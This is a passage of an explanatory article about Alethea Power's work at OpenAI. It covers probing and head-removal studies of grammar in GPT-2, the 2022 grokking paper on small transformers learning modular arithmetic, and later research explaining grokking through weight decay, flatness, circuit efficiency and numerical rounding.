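# Alethea Power: research at OpenAI and the discovery of grokking

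## Entering OpenAI through the Scholars program and studying grammar in GPT-2

Alethea Power is a software engineer and machine-learning researcher who came to OpenAI in 2020. They are known in the field mostly as first author of the paper that named grokking, in which a neural network reaches high accuracy on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Before that paper, while new to machine learning, Power did a smaller project to find the parts of the language model GPT-2 that carry information about English grammar.

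### The basic terms

A neural network is a long mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. It runs examples through the formula and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly. Each round of adjustments is called an optimization step, and training usually takes thousands of steps or more.

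A network learns from examples called the training set, and researchers test it on examples they held back, called the validation set. Power explained the difference to a general audience in a talk transcribed in *OpenAI Lightning Talks* (2022), published by Girl Geek X, which organizes events for women in technology. Power compared the training set to classroom teaching and the validation set to a pop quiz, except that the network retains nothing from the quiz, so researchers can use the same one again five minutes later. Generalization means answering correctly on examples outside the training set, while overfitting means fitting the training set well but doing poorly on unseen examples. Power gave the example of a network learning addition from a training set with too many even numbers. The network may learn that answers are usually even, which improves its accuracy on the training set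 but reduces it on other examples.

GPT-2 is a language model trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. Like most modern language models, it is a transformer. Each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model's layers revise in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the ones before it, and mixes in information from them in those proportions. This is how the numbers for a verb can come to reflect which noun is its subject. GPT-2 small, the version Power studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

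Researchers can inspect all of those weights, but they learn very little from a list of millions of numbers. Interpretability is research into how a trained network represents and processes information internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this research to the 1980s. They attribute its difficulty to training, because people specify how a model learns but don't have the same control over what it learns.

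### From server outages to the Scholars program

Power's earlier jobs were in keeping large computer systems running. *Alethea Power Resume* (2020) lists a degree in applied mathematics from the University of Georgia (2000), a master's in philosophy of mind from the University of Edinburgh (2008), and several jobs administering servers and networks. At Facebook, from 2009 to 2013, Power designed and wrote FBAR, a service that repaired server outages automatically. According to the résumé, FBAR managed 450,000 machines and did the work of 600 full-time engineers, though the speaker profile in Girl Geek X's *Alethea Power* gives the number of machines as 400,000. In 2018 and 2019 Power built a similar service at Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. In a talk in Girl Geek X's *Zendesk Lightning Talks & Panel* (2019), Power explained that an alert that would once have woken an engineer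 to follow written instructions now triggers repair code instead.

In the 2022 talk, Power said they had wanted to work in AI for about ten years and had assumed they would first need to study full-time for a while. At an OpenAI networking dinner in 2019, a recruiter told them that the company required neither a degree nor a background in AI, and introduced them to the OpenAI Scholars program.

The program paid people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering to study deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and finish an open-source project. For the 2020 class, OpenAI (2019) offered eight people $8,500 a month for four months, $25,000 in cloud-computing credits, and weekly video meetings with a mentor. Applicants needed at least two years of software engineering experience but didn't need any in machine learning. The year before, OpenAI (2019) had chosen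 eight scholars from 550 applicants.

OpenAI also asked its scholars to document their studies in public, and Power started a blog, *Learning Out Loud*. Its first post, *Starting from Scratch*, dates from February 2020. "I haven't studied machine learning and I don't have a PhD," Power wrote there, adding that the field had felt intimidating and that they hoped to encourage other people in the same position. Power did have some relevant background, including a mathematics degree, long experience as an engineer, and an Edinburgh philosophy dissertation about how neural networks represent human concepts, but the practical work of training networks was new to them. A later post explains why deep learning needs different hardware from ordinary software and how a beginner can get access to it.

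OpenAI lists Power's mentor as Christine Payne, who appears in the 2022 transcript as Christine McLeavey. She was a classical pianist who had been in the first Scholars class and had created MuseNet, a model that generates music. Besides the final project, Power wrote their own transformer and trained it on Wikipedia text to a perplexity of 39.9, roughly equivalent to choosing each next token from 40 equally likely ones. They also taught the other scholars a class on the transformer. The pandemic began about three weeks after Power joined. OpenAI had planned to end the term on June 5, 2020, but Power's résumé lists them as a scholar into July.

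### Building the grammar datasets

Power's write-up of the final project, *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, begins with the reason for doing interpretability research. A person who writes ordinary software decides what it will do. In deep learning, a person supplies mathematics and data, a computer produces the software from them, and most likely nobody knows how the result works. Power thought it extremely important to find out because AI systems already had a huge impact on people's lives, but named no particular danger. Studying grammar in GPT-2, which had been state of the art in early 2019, was simply a manageable first project.

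Power needed sentences with a grammatical label on every word and built three sets of them. Two labeled each word's part of speech, one simply (verb) and the other in more detail (verb, past tense). The third labeled syntactic dependencies, the roles words play in relation to other words. In Power's example, "I enjoyed this project!", "I" is a pronoun by part of speech and a subject by dependency, and "project" is a noun and a direct object.

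Power started with the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences judged grammatical or ungrammatical, and removed the ungrammatical ones. The labels came from spaCy, a language-processing library. Since spaCy and GPT-2 split text into tokens differently, Power kept only the sentences in which both produced the same number of tokens, so that each label could be matched to one GPT-2 token. That left too few sentences, so Power downloaded a few months' worth of web pages and added any sentence that passed the same token test and whose full sequence of labels matched that of a sentence already in the set.

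| Dataset | Distinct label sequences | Training sentences | Validation sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple part of speech | 2,837 | 222,794 | 15,903 | 16,017 |
| Detailed part of speech | 3,162 | 125,756 | 8,948 | 9,226 |
| Syntactic dependencies | 2,643 | 333,427 | 23,962 | 24,119 |

These sets are large for a project of a few months, but most of the sequences in them are rare. Only 157 of the 2,643 dependency sequences had more than 500 training sentences. The matching rule also makes the sentences more regular than web text in general, and any mistakes spaCy made became errors in the labels.

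### Reading grammar off each layer

GPT-2 normally ends in a linear layer that turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Power replaced this layer with three small classifiers, one for each kind of label. Each classifier was a single linear layer that multiplied a token's list of numbers by a table of weights, added a constant, and converted the result into a probability for every possible label. Power froze GPT-2 so that training changed only the classifiers, then repeated the training at every depth, from the raw embedding (layer 0) to layer 12, and recorded the loss after each pass through the data. This technique is called probing. If a classifier this simple quickly reaches a low loss at some layer, that layer must contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

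For dependencies, the loss fell steadily through layer 5 and then rose. Both kinds of part-of-speech label were easiest to read at layer 3. Power found this order unsurprising, since a word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone, while its role in the sentence depends on the words around it.

To explain why the loss rose after layer 5, Power guessed that the first half of the network mainly processes the incoming words and the second half the words GPT-2 is about to predict. To test this, they shifted the dependency labels one place to the left, so that the classifier at each position predicted the role of the next word. The loss then stayed high through the first half of the network and was lowest at layer 8. It was also higher overall, which makes sense because several continuations are usually possible and the labels record only one.

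Power called this convincing evidence for the two halves. It fits the guess, but some improvement in the later layers was almost certain because the model predicts the next word directly from its last layer. The best reading came at layer 8, well before the end. This is harder to explain, and Power did not offer an explanation.

The result for incoming words agreed with what others had found. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019), which measured how much of GPT-2's attention connects grammatically related words, had already cited work in which the middle layers of transformers predicted dependencies best. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in such models, reports the same pattern from earlier reviews. Power's result, layer 5 of 12, is therefore credible but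 not new. The use of shifted labels is more original.

However, a well-known limit of probing is that a classifier can show that information is present in a layer without showing that the model uses it. Someone might be able to work out from GPT-2's numbers which word is the subject even if nothing later in the network depends on that fact. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses a related worry, that a complicated classifier may infer features the network never uses. Power's linear classifiers were a sensible precaution against this second problem, but they did not solve the first. Graichen and colleagues think growing awareness of such limits may be why probing has declined. In their database, probing studies of BERT-style models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

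### Removing attention heads one at a time

After probing, Power investigated which attention heads supplied the grammatical information. They removed the layers of GPT-2 above those where the information had appeared and kept the trained classifiers on top. For dependencies, this left five layers of 12 heads each, or 60 candidates.

The first method came from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). It multiplies each head's output by a coefficient ξ, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the head is removed. A head's importance is the average size of the derivative ∂L/∂ξ, where L is the loss. A large derivative means that a small change to the head would change the loss a lot. The method is fast because one forward and one backward run through the network give the derivatives for all heads.

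But the derivative describes how the loss changes when ξ moves slightly away from 1, and removing a head takes ξ all the way to 0. If the loss doesn't change linearly between those values, the estimate can be wrong. Power removed each head in turn, found that the estimates tracked the actual change in loss poorly, and used removal from then on.

Michel and colleagues had preferred nearly the opposite. They wanted to remove many heads at once, and ranking heads by the derivative gave better results than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone. This let them remove up to 20% of the heads from a translation model, and 40% from the language model BERT, without noticeable harm. Both findings can be right, because the effect of removing one head alone is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it along with 30 others.

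That also counts against Power's description of removing a single head as a "definitive" measure of its importance. In one part of the translation model, Michel and colleagues found that only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in half of those 8 cases the translations improved. Most heads were redundant given the rest. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant.

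Power then dealt with some of this by removing more and more heads for each of the 30 most common dependency sequences, searching for the combination that gave the lowest loss. Similar sentence structures needed similar sets of heads, and simpler structures needed fewer. Many individual dependency labels seemed to rely on very few heads. Power thought it "extremely likely" that the resulting maps showed which heads were involved in understanding each structure. They described no test of the maps on new sentences, whereas Michel and colleagues had checked a second dataset and found that the same heads tended to matter.

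A bigger reservation is that Power measured the loss of the added classifier on a GPT-2 with its upper layers missing. A rise in that loss when a head is removed shows that the head helps make grammar readable at layer 5, but not whether the complete GPT-2 relies on the same head to predict the next word. Testing that would require an intervention on the complete model. Graichen and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on Gemma 2B, a later model from Google. Pushing the model's internal numbers for a Spanish sentence toward their English counterparts flipped the verb it predicted between singular and plural. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervene on the model at all.

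Power ended the write-up with a list of next steps. They wanted to know whether the heads needed for a whole sentence are just the combined heads needed for each of its labels. They also suspected that GPT-2's embeddings cluster by part of speech, and that the "grammatical" heads use the boundaries between clusters. After the program, Power applied for a permanent job at OpenAI, received three offers, and joined a team that was trying to teach neural networks to reason and do mathematics.

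## The grokking experiments, from the forgotten training run to the published paper

The team Power joined trained small networks on arithmetic. The networks tended to reach 100% accuracy on the training set while getting almost everything in the validation set wrong. In the 2022 talk that Girl Geek X transcribed, Power compared such a network to a child who knows to answer "10" to "six plus four" but has no idea how to add.

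### A run left going over a vacation

Power told the audience that the team got lucky when a coworker, whom Power did not name, went on vacation and forgot to stop one of these experiments. The coworker came back a week later to find that, long after the network had memorized its training set, its validation loss had started to fall and its validation accuracy had climbed to 100%. The team reproduced this many times, on various tasks and with two separately written programs, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

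Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* retells the story and says Power told it at "a conference in San Francisco". Power's remarks in the article match the Girl Geek X transcript, so the conference was the OpenAI Girl Geek Dinner of September 14, 2022. Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Girl Geek Dinner 2022* (2022) describes an evening of short talks for just over 120 people at OpenAI's new office in the Mission district and links to a YouTube recording. The description of Welch Labs' educational video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) links to the origin story at 20 minutes and 36 seconds in a recording, and says the video's maker could not reach the team for comment on the story.

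Quanta calls Power the "team leader", but the event page lists Power as a member of technical staff, and in the talk Power spoke of joining the team, not leading it.

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a somewhat different account. It says that the OpenAI researchers Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, found that the models had learned to add, and teamed up with colleagues to study why. The article mentions neither Power nor a vacation, and it quotes neither Burda nor Edwards, whereas Power's account comes directly from a member of the team. Both accounts could describe the same event, since the week in Power's account is also days rather than hours,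 but it remains unclear who went on vacation.

The team named the effect after "grok", a Martian word that literally means "to drink" in Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Power used a broader definition from the novel, "to understand so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the observed". By the early 1980s, programmers had borrowed the word to mean knowing a tool so well that it becomes part of you. In machine learning, grokking now has a narrower meaning that can be checked from two accuracy curves and doesn't depend on whether a network understands anything.

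### A workshop poster in 2021, a preprint in 2022

The grokking work dates from roughly a year before January 2022, when the team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv. Press accounts often start the story with the posting. Quanta gives the January 2022 date, and MIT Technology Review, writing in March 2024, says "two years ago".

The team first presented it at Math-AI, a workshop on mathematical reasoning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) set a submission deadline of February 26, 2021, so the forgotten run almost certainly happened before then. This timing also fits Power's recollection that the paper came out about a year after they joined the team, since their time as a scholar ended in July 2020.

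Submissions were limited to four pages of main text. All accepted papers were presented in a virtual poster session, and the organizers also chose a few for talks. The schedule in ICLR's *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence* lists three such talks on May 7, 2021, none of them about grokking, so the grokking paper was only a poster. The workshop did not count as formal publication, so the paper could still be published elsewhere. Researchers usually cite the 2022 version.

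The paper is number 20 in the Math-AI workshop's *Accepted Papers*, with Edwards listed first and Power second. OpenAI's description, published with the code, gives the order now used in citations: Power, Burda, Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra. Lists of accepted papers often copy the submission form, so the difference is weak evidence about who did what.

OpenAI's "grok" repository contains the code for the grokking experiments and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository's creation to April 12, 2021, the day final versions of the workshop papers were due. xAI introduced its chatbot more than two years later, in *Announcing Grok* (2023).

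### Tables of unrelated symbols

Every experiment in the paper starts from a table of results for a rule that combines two elements a and b into a third, written a∘b = c. A school multiplication table is one example. The team wrote out every equation in a table, picked a random portion as the training set and kept the rest as the validation set. To do well on the validation set, a network has to correctly fill in the cells left out of training.

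Most of the rules came from modular arithmetic, in which a fixed set of numbers wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 11 + 3 = 2 modulo 12. (Power credited the clock comparison to McLeavey, their former mentor.) The team worked modulo 97, which is like a clock with 97 hours numbered 0 to 96.

This clock has no fractions, so dividing 5 by 3 means finding the number that gives 5 when you multiply it by 3. That number is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102 and 102 − 97 = 5. Since 97 is prime, there is exactly one such number unless the divisor is 0. With 97 choices for the number being divided and 96 for the divisor, the full division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations.

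The network receives each number as its own token, whose embedding starts out random, so nothing in the input shows that 34 comes after 33, or even that these are numbers. To convey this, the team printed one table with English, Hebrew and Greek letters in place of the numbers and invited readers to guess the operation.

With the numbers disguised this way, some operations that look different to a person become the same problem. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97. The first three powers are 5, 25 and 28 (since 125 − 97 = 28). Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 5 × 25 = 28 corresponds to 1 + 2 = 3. If you leave out zero, multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Division likewise corresponds to subtraction, and the team found that networks needed about the same share of the table for both.

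The network was a transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer, and about 400,000 weights, hundreds of times fewer than GPT-2 small. It received the tokens for a, ∘, b and the equals sign, and the loss depended only on its prediction of c. Though small, the network had more than enough weights to memorize, with about 86 for each of the 4,656 equations in half of the division table.

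### A million steps of division

The paper's best-known result comes from a single long run on division modulo 97, with half of the table as the training set. Each optimization step used 512 equations, so the network went through the whole training set about once every nine steps.

| Optimization steps | Passes through the training set | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
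| 1,000 | about 110 | near perfect | very low |
| 100,000 | about 11,000 | near perfect | still low |
| close to 1,000,000 | about 110,000 | near perfect | near perfect |

By step 1,000, the network had fitted its training set. Its validation loss had been rising since around step 100, which is the usual sign of overfitting, so a researcher would have had good reason to stop training. The validation loss kept rising until about step 100,000 and then fell.

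The second fall in the loss resembles double descent, a pattern in which the validation loss falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger or trains for longer. Power and the coauthors thought grokking might be something different. In their experiments, the second fall came long after the training loss had become very small, in some cases after tens of thousands of passes through the data, and the validation accuracy never dipped.

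This run is an extreme case of late generalization because it was trained without weight decay, a training rule that usually makes a model generalize much sooner. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalize at all. With more data, validation accuracy followed training accuracy more closely.

The plot also makes the change look more sudden than it was. The improvement began around step 100,000 and finished close to step 1,000,000, which is most of the run. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, that stretch takes up no more room than the stretch from 100 to 1,000. Power's talk of an "aha" moment suggests a sudden change too, as does the comparison to a lightbulb in both MIT Technology Review and Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*.

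### Less data means a longer wait

To measure how the delay depends on the amount of data, the team switched to the table for S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each equation in the table combines two rearrangements by doing one after the other, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations.

Networks normally end up less accurate when trained on less data. In these experiments, over a range of training-set sizes, networks with less data still reached 100% validation accuracy but took much longer. When the training set held around 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table (144 equations) raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. These increases compound, so removing five points makes the time roughly 5 to 8 times as long (1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵).

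As the training set shrank, the time needed to fit it tended to fall, staying between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The time needed to generalize grew, so the gap between the two widened. The team saw a similar exponential increase in generalization time on every task where they could get networks to generalize.

If a network hasn't generalized by the time a researcher stops training it, it might never do so, or it might just need more steps. The team trained networks on about a dozen operations, and for some of these the networks didn't generalize within the steps allowed. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, networks memorized the training set but failed to generalize even when trained on 95% of the table. Those runs stopped at 100,000 steps, so they don't rule out later generalization. They did use weight decay, which makes the comparison with the division run imperfect.

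Among the operations that did work, symmetric ones such as x + y, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, tended to need less data than closely related operations such as x − y, where it does. The team suspected that this was partly because transformers can learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the positions of the tokens. Networks also learned an artificial rule that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. This rule isn't a standard mathematical operation, so grokking doesn't require a table as orderly as the one for addition.

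### Weight decay and other training methods

Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks the network's weights toward zero. In addition to the usual update, each optimization step subtracts ηλw from every weight w, where η is the learning rate (which controls the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. In the paper's standard setting, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay removes 0.1% of every weight per step. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would shrink by half in about 700 steps, so weights stay large only if they keep helping to lower it.

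The team compared weight decay with other changes to training, using the S5 table and measuring how much of it a network needed in order to generalize:

- Weight decay had by far the largest effect. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes.
- Pulling the weights back toward their random starting values, instead of toward zero, also helped, but not as much. The team concluded that small weights suit these tasks, and that this explains some of the benefit of weight decay but not all of it.
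- Adding noise helped too, either by computing each step from a random batch of equations instead of the full training set or by randomly disturbing the weights. The team suspected that noise steers training toward solutions that generalize better.
- The learning rate had to be about right. Outside a range of roughly a factor of ten, networks did not generalize.

These comparisons come from one table and a limited number of training steps. They show which methods let the network generalize from less data within that limit, but a method that did badly might have worked in a longer run. The division run had already generalized without weight decay, so weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't necessary for it.

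### Circles and clusters in the weights

The team then looked inside networks that had generalized. The last layer of each network holds a separate list of weights for each symbol it can give as an answer. The team compared these lists by plotting them with t-SNE, which turns each list into a point on a flat page and is designed to keep similar lists close together.

For modular addition, the points in some networks formed a circle. The team drew a line from each number to the number 8 higher, and the lines traced a path around the circle. Repeatedly adding 8 modulo 97 reaches every number once before returning to the start, so the path includes all 97 numbers. The network received no explicit information that its symbols were numbers or that they wrapped around.

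For S5, the points formed clusters that matched cosets, a standard grouping in the theory of S5. A family of rearrangements is closed if doing any two of them in a row gives a member of the family. Following every member of a closed family with the same extra rearrangement produces a coset. Again, nothing in the training data marked these groupings.

t-SNE can produce misleading shapes, since it distorts larger distances to fit everything on a page. It had no information about addition or cosets, however, so it is unlikely to have produced such a close match with the mathematics by accident. The patterns were also clearer in networks trained with weight decay, the method that helped generalization most.

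In the talk, Power went further and said that the network had built the mathematical structure that "allowed it to actually solve the problem". The plots don't establish this, because a network can contain a pattern without using it. The same limitation applied to Power's probing of GPT-2. Quanta points out that the paper did not identify the method the network had found. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later identified one by analyzing a simpler network that had grokked modular addition.

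## What later research made of the paper's explanations

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named grokking and described it in detail in *Grokking*, but they explained it only tentatively. Their main conjecture was that the noise from training on random batches drives a network toward "flatter/simpler solutions" that generalize better.

### Noise and flat solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, and sharp if some small change raises it a lot. In a preliminary check, Power and the coauthors trained networks on the S5 table from different random starting weights, and stopped when about half had reached high validation accuracy. They then estimated each network's sharpness. The sharper networks tended to have lower validation accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.795. (A value of −1 would mean that the ranking by sharpness was the exact reverse of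 the ranking by accuracy.)

The correlation is strong, but it comes from a single table. It can't show whether flatness caused the networks to generalize or only accompanied generalization, and it doesn't test the role of noise.

Noise turned out to be unnecessary for generalization. Some of the paper's own networks generalized without it when they had enough data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the full training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. Their networks still grokked consistently with weight decay.

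The evidence on flatness is more mixed. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked a measure called relative flatness while a transformer grokked modular arithmetic. The network stayed sharp while memorizing and became much flatter around the time it began to generalize. When they penalized flat solutions in image and text models, the models generalized later than usual. They concluded that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalization.

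In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) pushed networks toward flat solutions with a method that finds nearby weights where the loss is especially high and adjusts the network to lower the loss there. Without weight decay, the method produced very flat solutions on modular addition, but none of the 180 runs generalized. With weight decay alone, 99% of 200 runs generalized, even though they ended at sharper solutions. Combining the two cut the number of passes through the training set needed to generalize by up to a factor of four, though each pass took more computation.

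Flatness alone is therefore not enough for a network to generalize. Whether it is necessary depends partly on how you measure it, because relative flatness can change when a network becomes more confident without changing any of its answers. The paper's correlation between flatness and generalization probably means that flatness accompanies generalization, and may speed it up, but doesn't cause it by itself.

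### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues first worked out what a grokked network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, then analyzed its weights. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle, and combines them with those of b using the school identity

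cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for sines. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The network added up the scores from five frequencies, and the correct answer had the highest total because only it scored well on all five.

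This may also explain the circle in the 2022 plots, where neighboring numbers differed by 8. At frequency 12 modulo 97, adding 8 turns the angle by 96/97 of a full circle, which lands on the neighboring point.

Unlike those plots, this analysis included tests of whether the network used the pattern. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence that this network added by rotation.

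Other networks may use different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same addition task. For tables like S5, researchers have disagreed about whether networks use a generalization of the rotation method or one based on cosets, the groupings Power and the coauthors had seen in their plots.

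Knowing the five frequencies let Nanda and colleagues look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training set without them. Training fell into three phases:

| Optimization steps | Inside the network | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training set | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms | Still high |
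| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized answers | Falls suddenly |

Most of the rotation method was thus in place before the network's performance on unseen sums improved.

### Why small weights might help

The rotation method explains what the network learned, but not why training replaced a solution that already fitted the data. Several theories explain the change in terms of the size of the weights.

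*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model with only two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example. Starting from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, training quickly reaches roughly 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 2 as the answer to 3 + 1. From then on, only weight decay has much effect. It slowly moves the weights toward 1 and 1, the smallest pair that fits, which adds any two numbers correctly.

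Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that something similar happens in larger networks. Large weights make it easy to fit the training set, but networks generalize best when the overall size of their weights is in a middle range. A network that starts with overly large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that memorizes the training data, and weight decay then gradually shrinks the weights into the better range. If the size starts at W₀ and the upper end of the range is W₁, this takes about ln(W₀/W₁)/γ, where γ is the decay strength. Halving the decay should therefore double the wait, and their experiments with a small artificial task showed this inverse relationship.

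They also used the theory to produce grokking on purpose. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000, with enlarged starting weights, and it generalized long after fitting the training set. They found weaker delays with film reviews and a sharp late improvement with molecules. The molecule networks had no weight decay, so something else must have helped them generalize. On arithmetic, the researchers almost eliminated grokking by holding the weights at a small size.

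### Competing circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues focused on how large the weights must be for each solution. They call an internal mechanism a circuit, and a circuit is efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights. In their theory, two circuits compete. One memorizes and forms quickly, while the other generalizes and forms slowly but is more efficient. Once both exist, weight decay favors the more efficient one.

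The amount of data matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, whereas a general rule already covers it. Harwani's paper constructs a simple network that needs one neuron per training example to memorize the data but can generalize with four neurons, however many examples there are. The two solutions are equally flat by one standard measure, but with enough data the generalizing one has smaller weights.

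It follows that there should be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that they believed nobody had reported:

- In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too small a part of its data. Their experiments confirmed this. Validation accuracy fell from very high to near zero around the critical amount, and the strength of weight decay made no difference to where it fell.
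- In semi-grokking, a network trained near the critical amount improves late but only to middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't strictly require it, so this result is weaker support.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for any of these theories, because Varma and colleagues predicted it from their theory and then found it. They left open why the generalizing circuit forms more slowly, which is much of what makes grokking strange. They also called the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since Power and coauthors' best-known run used none.

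### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues suspected that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits in some other, weaker way. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gave a different explanation, based partly on rounding errors.

A network gives each possible answer a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer scores 2 and the only other answer scores 0, the correct answer's probability is 88%. Doubling both scores raises that to 98%, which lowers the loss without changing which answer scores highest. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network has fitted its training set, further training mostly scales up the scores in this way, which delays any more useful change.

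Eventually the network can stop learning altogether. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct answer's score is roughly 17 above all the others, the other answers' contributions are lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer produces any adjustment to the weights.

Prieto and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that normally needed weight decay to grok did so without it, even though their weights grew substantially. In a separate test, they removed the part of each adjustment that only rescales the weights, and networks generalized without the long delay. Weight decay opposes the same rescaling, which would explain why it works so well.

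This is a serious problem for any theory in which the weights have to shrink. Prieto and colleagues found that with more data, networks begin to generalize before rounding errors stop them. That may explain why the network trained by Power and coauthors grokked without any regularization (a constraint on training such as weight decay), while Nanda and colleagues' networks never did. Power and coauthors used 50% of their table for training, and Nanda and colleagues used 30% of a different one.

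Other recent work supports a similar view that weight decay is helpful but not essential. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) mathematically solved a simplified model whose data contain one weak but reliable feature and many random ones. The model quickly uses the random features to fit the training set and learns the reliable one slowly, so it can grok without weight decay. Too much weight decay keeps the reliable feature from growing enough for the model to reach high accuracy.

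Experiments show the same limits, although the useful amount of decay varies with the setup:

- *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on a model with 12,000 weights learning addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a strength of 0.1, and none with a strength of 1.
- In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, none of five runs without weight decay generalized within 15,000 passes through the data. Every run with a strength of up to 0.003 did, but at 0.01 the networks couldn't even fit the training set.
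- *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks without weight decay that generalized and then lost the ability again. With a little weight decay, accuracy on unseen examples stayed high.

### When some of the answers are wrong

Power and the coauthors also tested what happens when the training set contains mistakes. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers to other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, which meant it had memorized the mistakes instead of ignoring them as exceptions to the rule. Up to 1,000 mistakes had little effect on generalization, but larger numbers made it much harder. They concluded that the networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorize the whole training set, so why they generalized at all needed explaining.

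In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues found networks that did correct the mistakes. They trained small two-layer networks on half the table for addition modulo 97, with random answers for 35% of the training equations. Without weight decay, the networks memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all the unseen sums right. With strong weight decay, they first memorized the wrong answers but later replaced them with the true ones, so their accuracy on the training labels fell to about 65%.

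They also found that neurons with regular, wave-like weights encoded the general rule, while the others stored the exceptions. Removing the irregular neurons one by one erased the wrong answers but left the rule intact. Weight decay had much the same effect during training.

The results probably differ mainly because the strength of the weight decay differed. Power and colleagues' standard setting removed 0.1% of each weight per step, while Doshi and colleagues' strongest successful setting removed 15%. Doshi and colleagues also found that weight decay was essential for full correction in a one-layer transformer, so the result isn't limited to their simplest networks.

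Their choice of loss may also have mattered. They used squared error, which limits the penalty for giving the true answer when the label is wrong. The loss in the 2022 paper grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in an answer that differs from the label, so it pushes the network harder toward memorizing. None of these experiments varies the differences between the two setups one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

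The two results may not conflict. Doshi and colleagues' networks also reached 100% training accuracy before they unlearned the wrong answers. Power and the coauthors reported that their networks reached 100%, but not whether accuracy fell later.

### Beyond small tables

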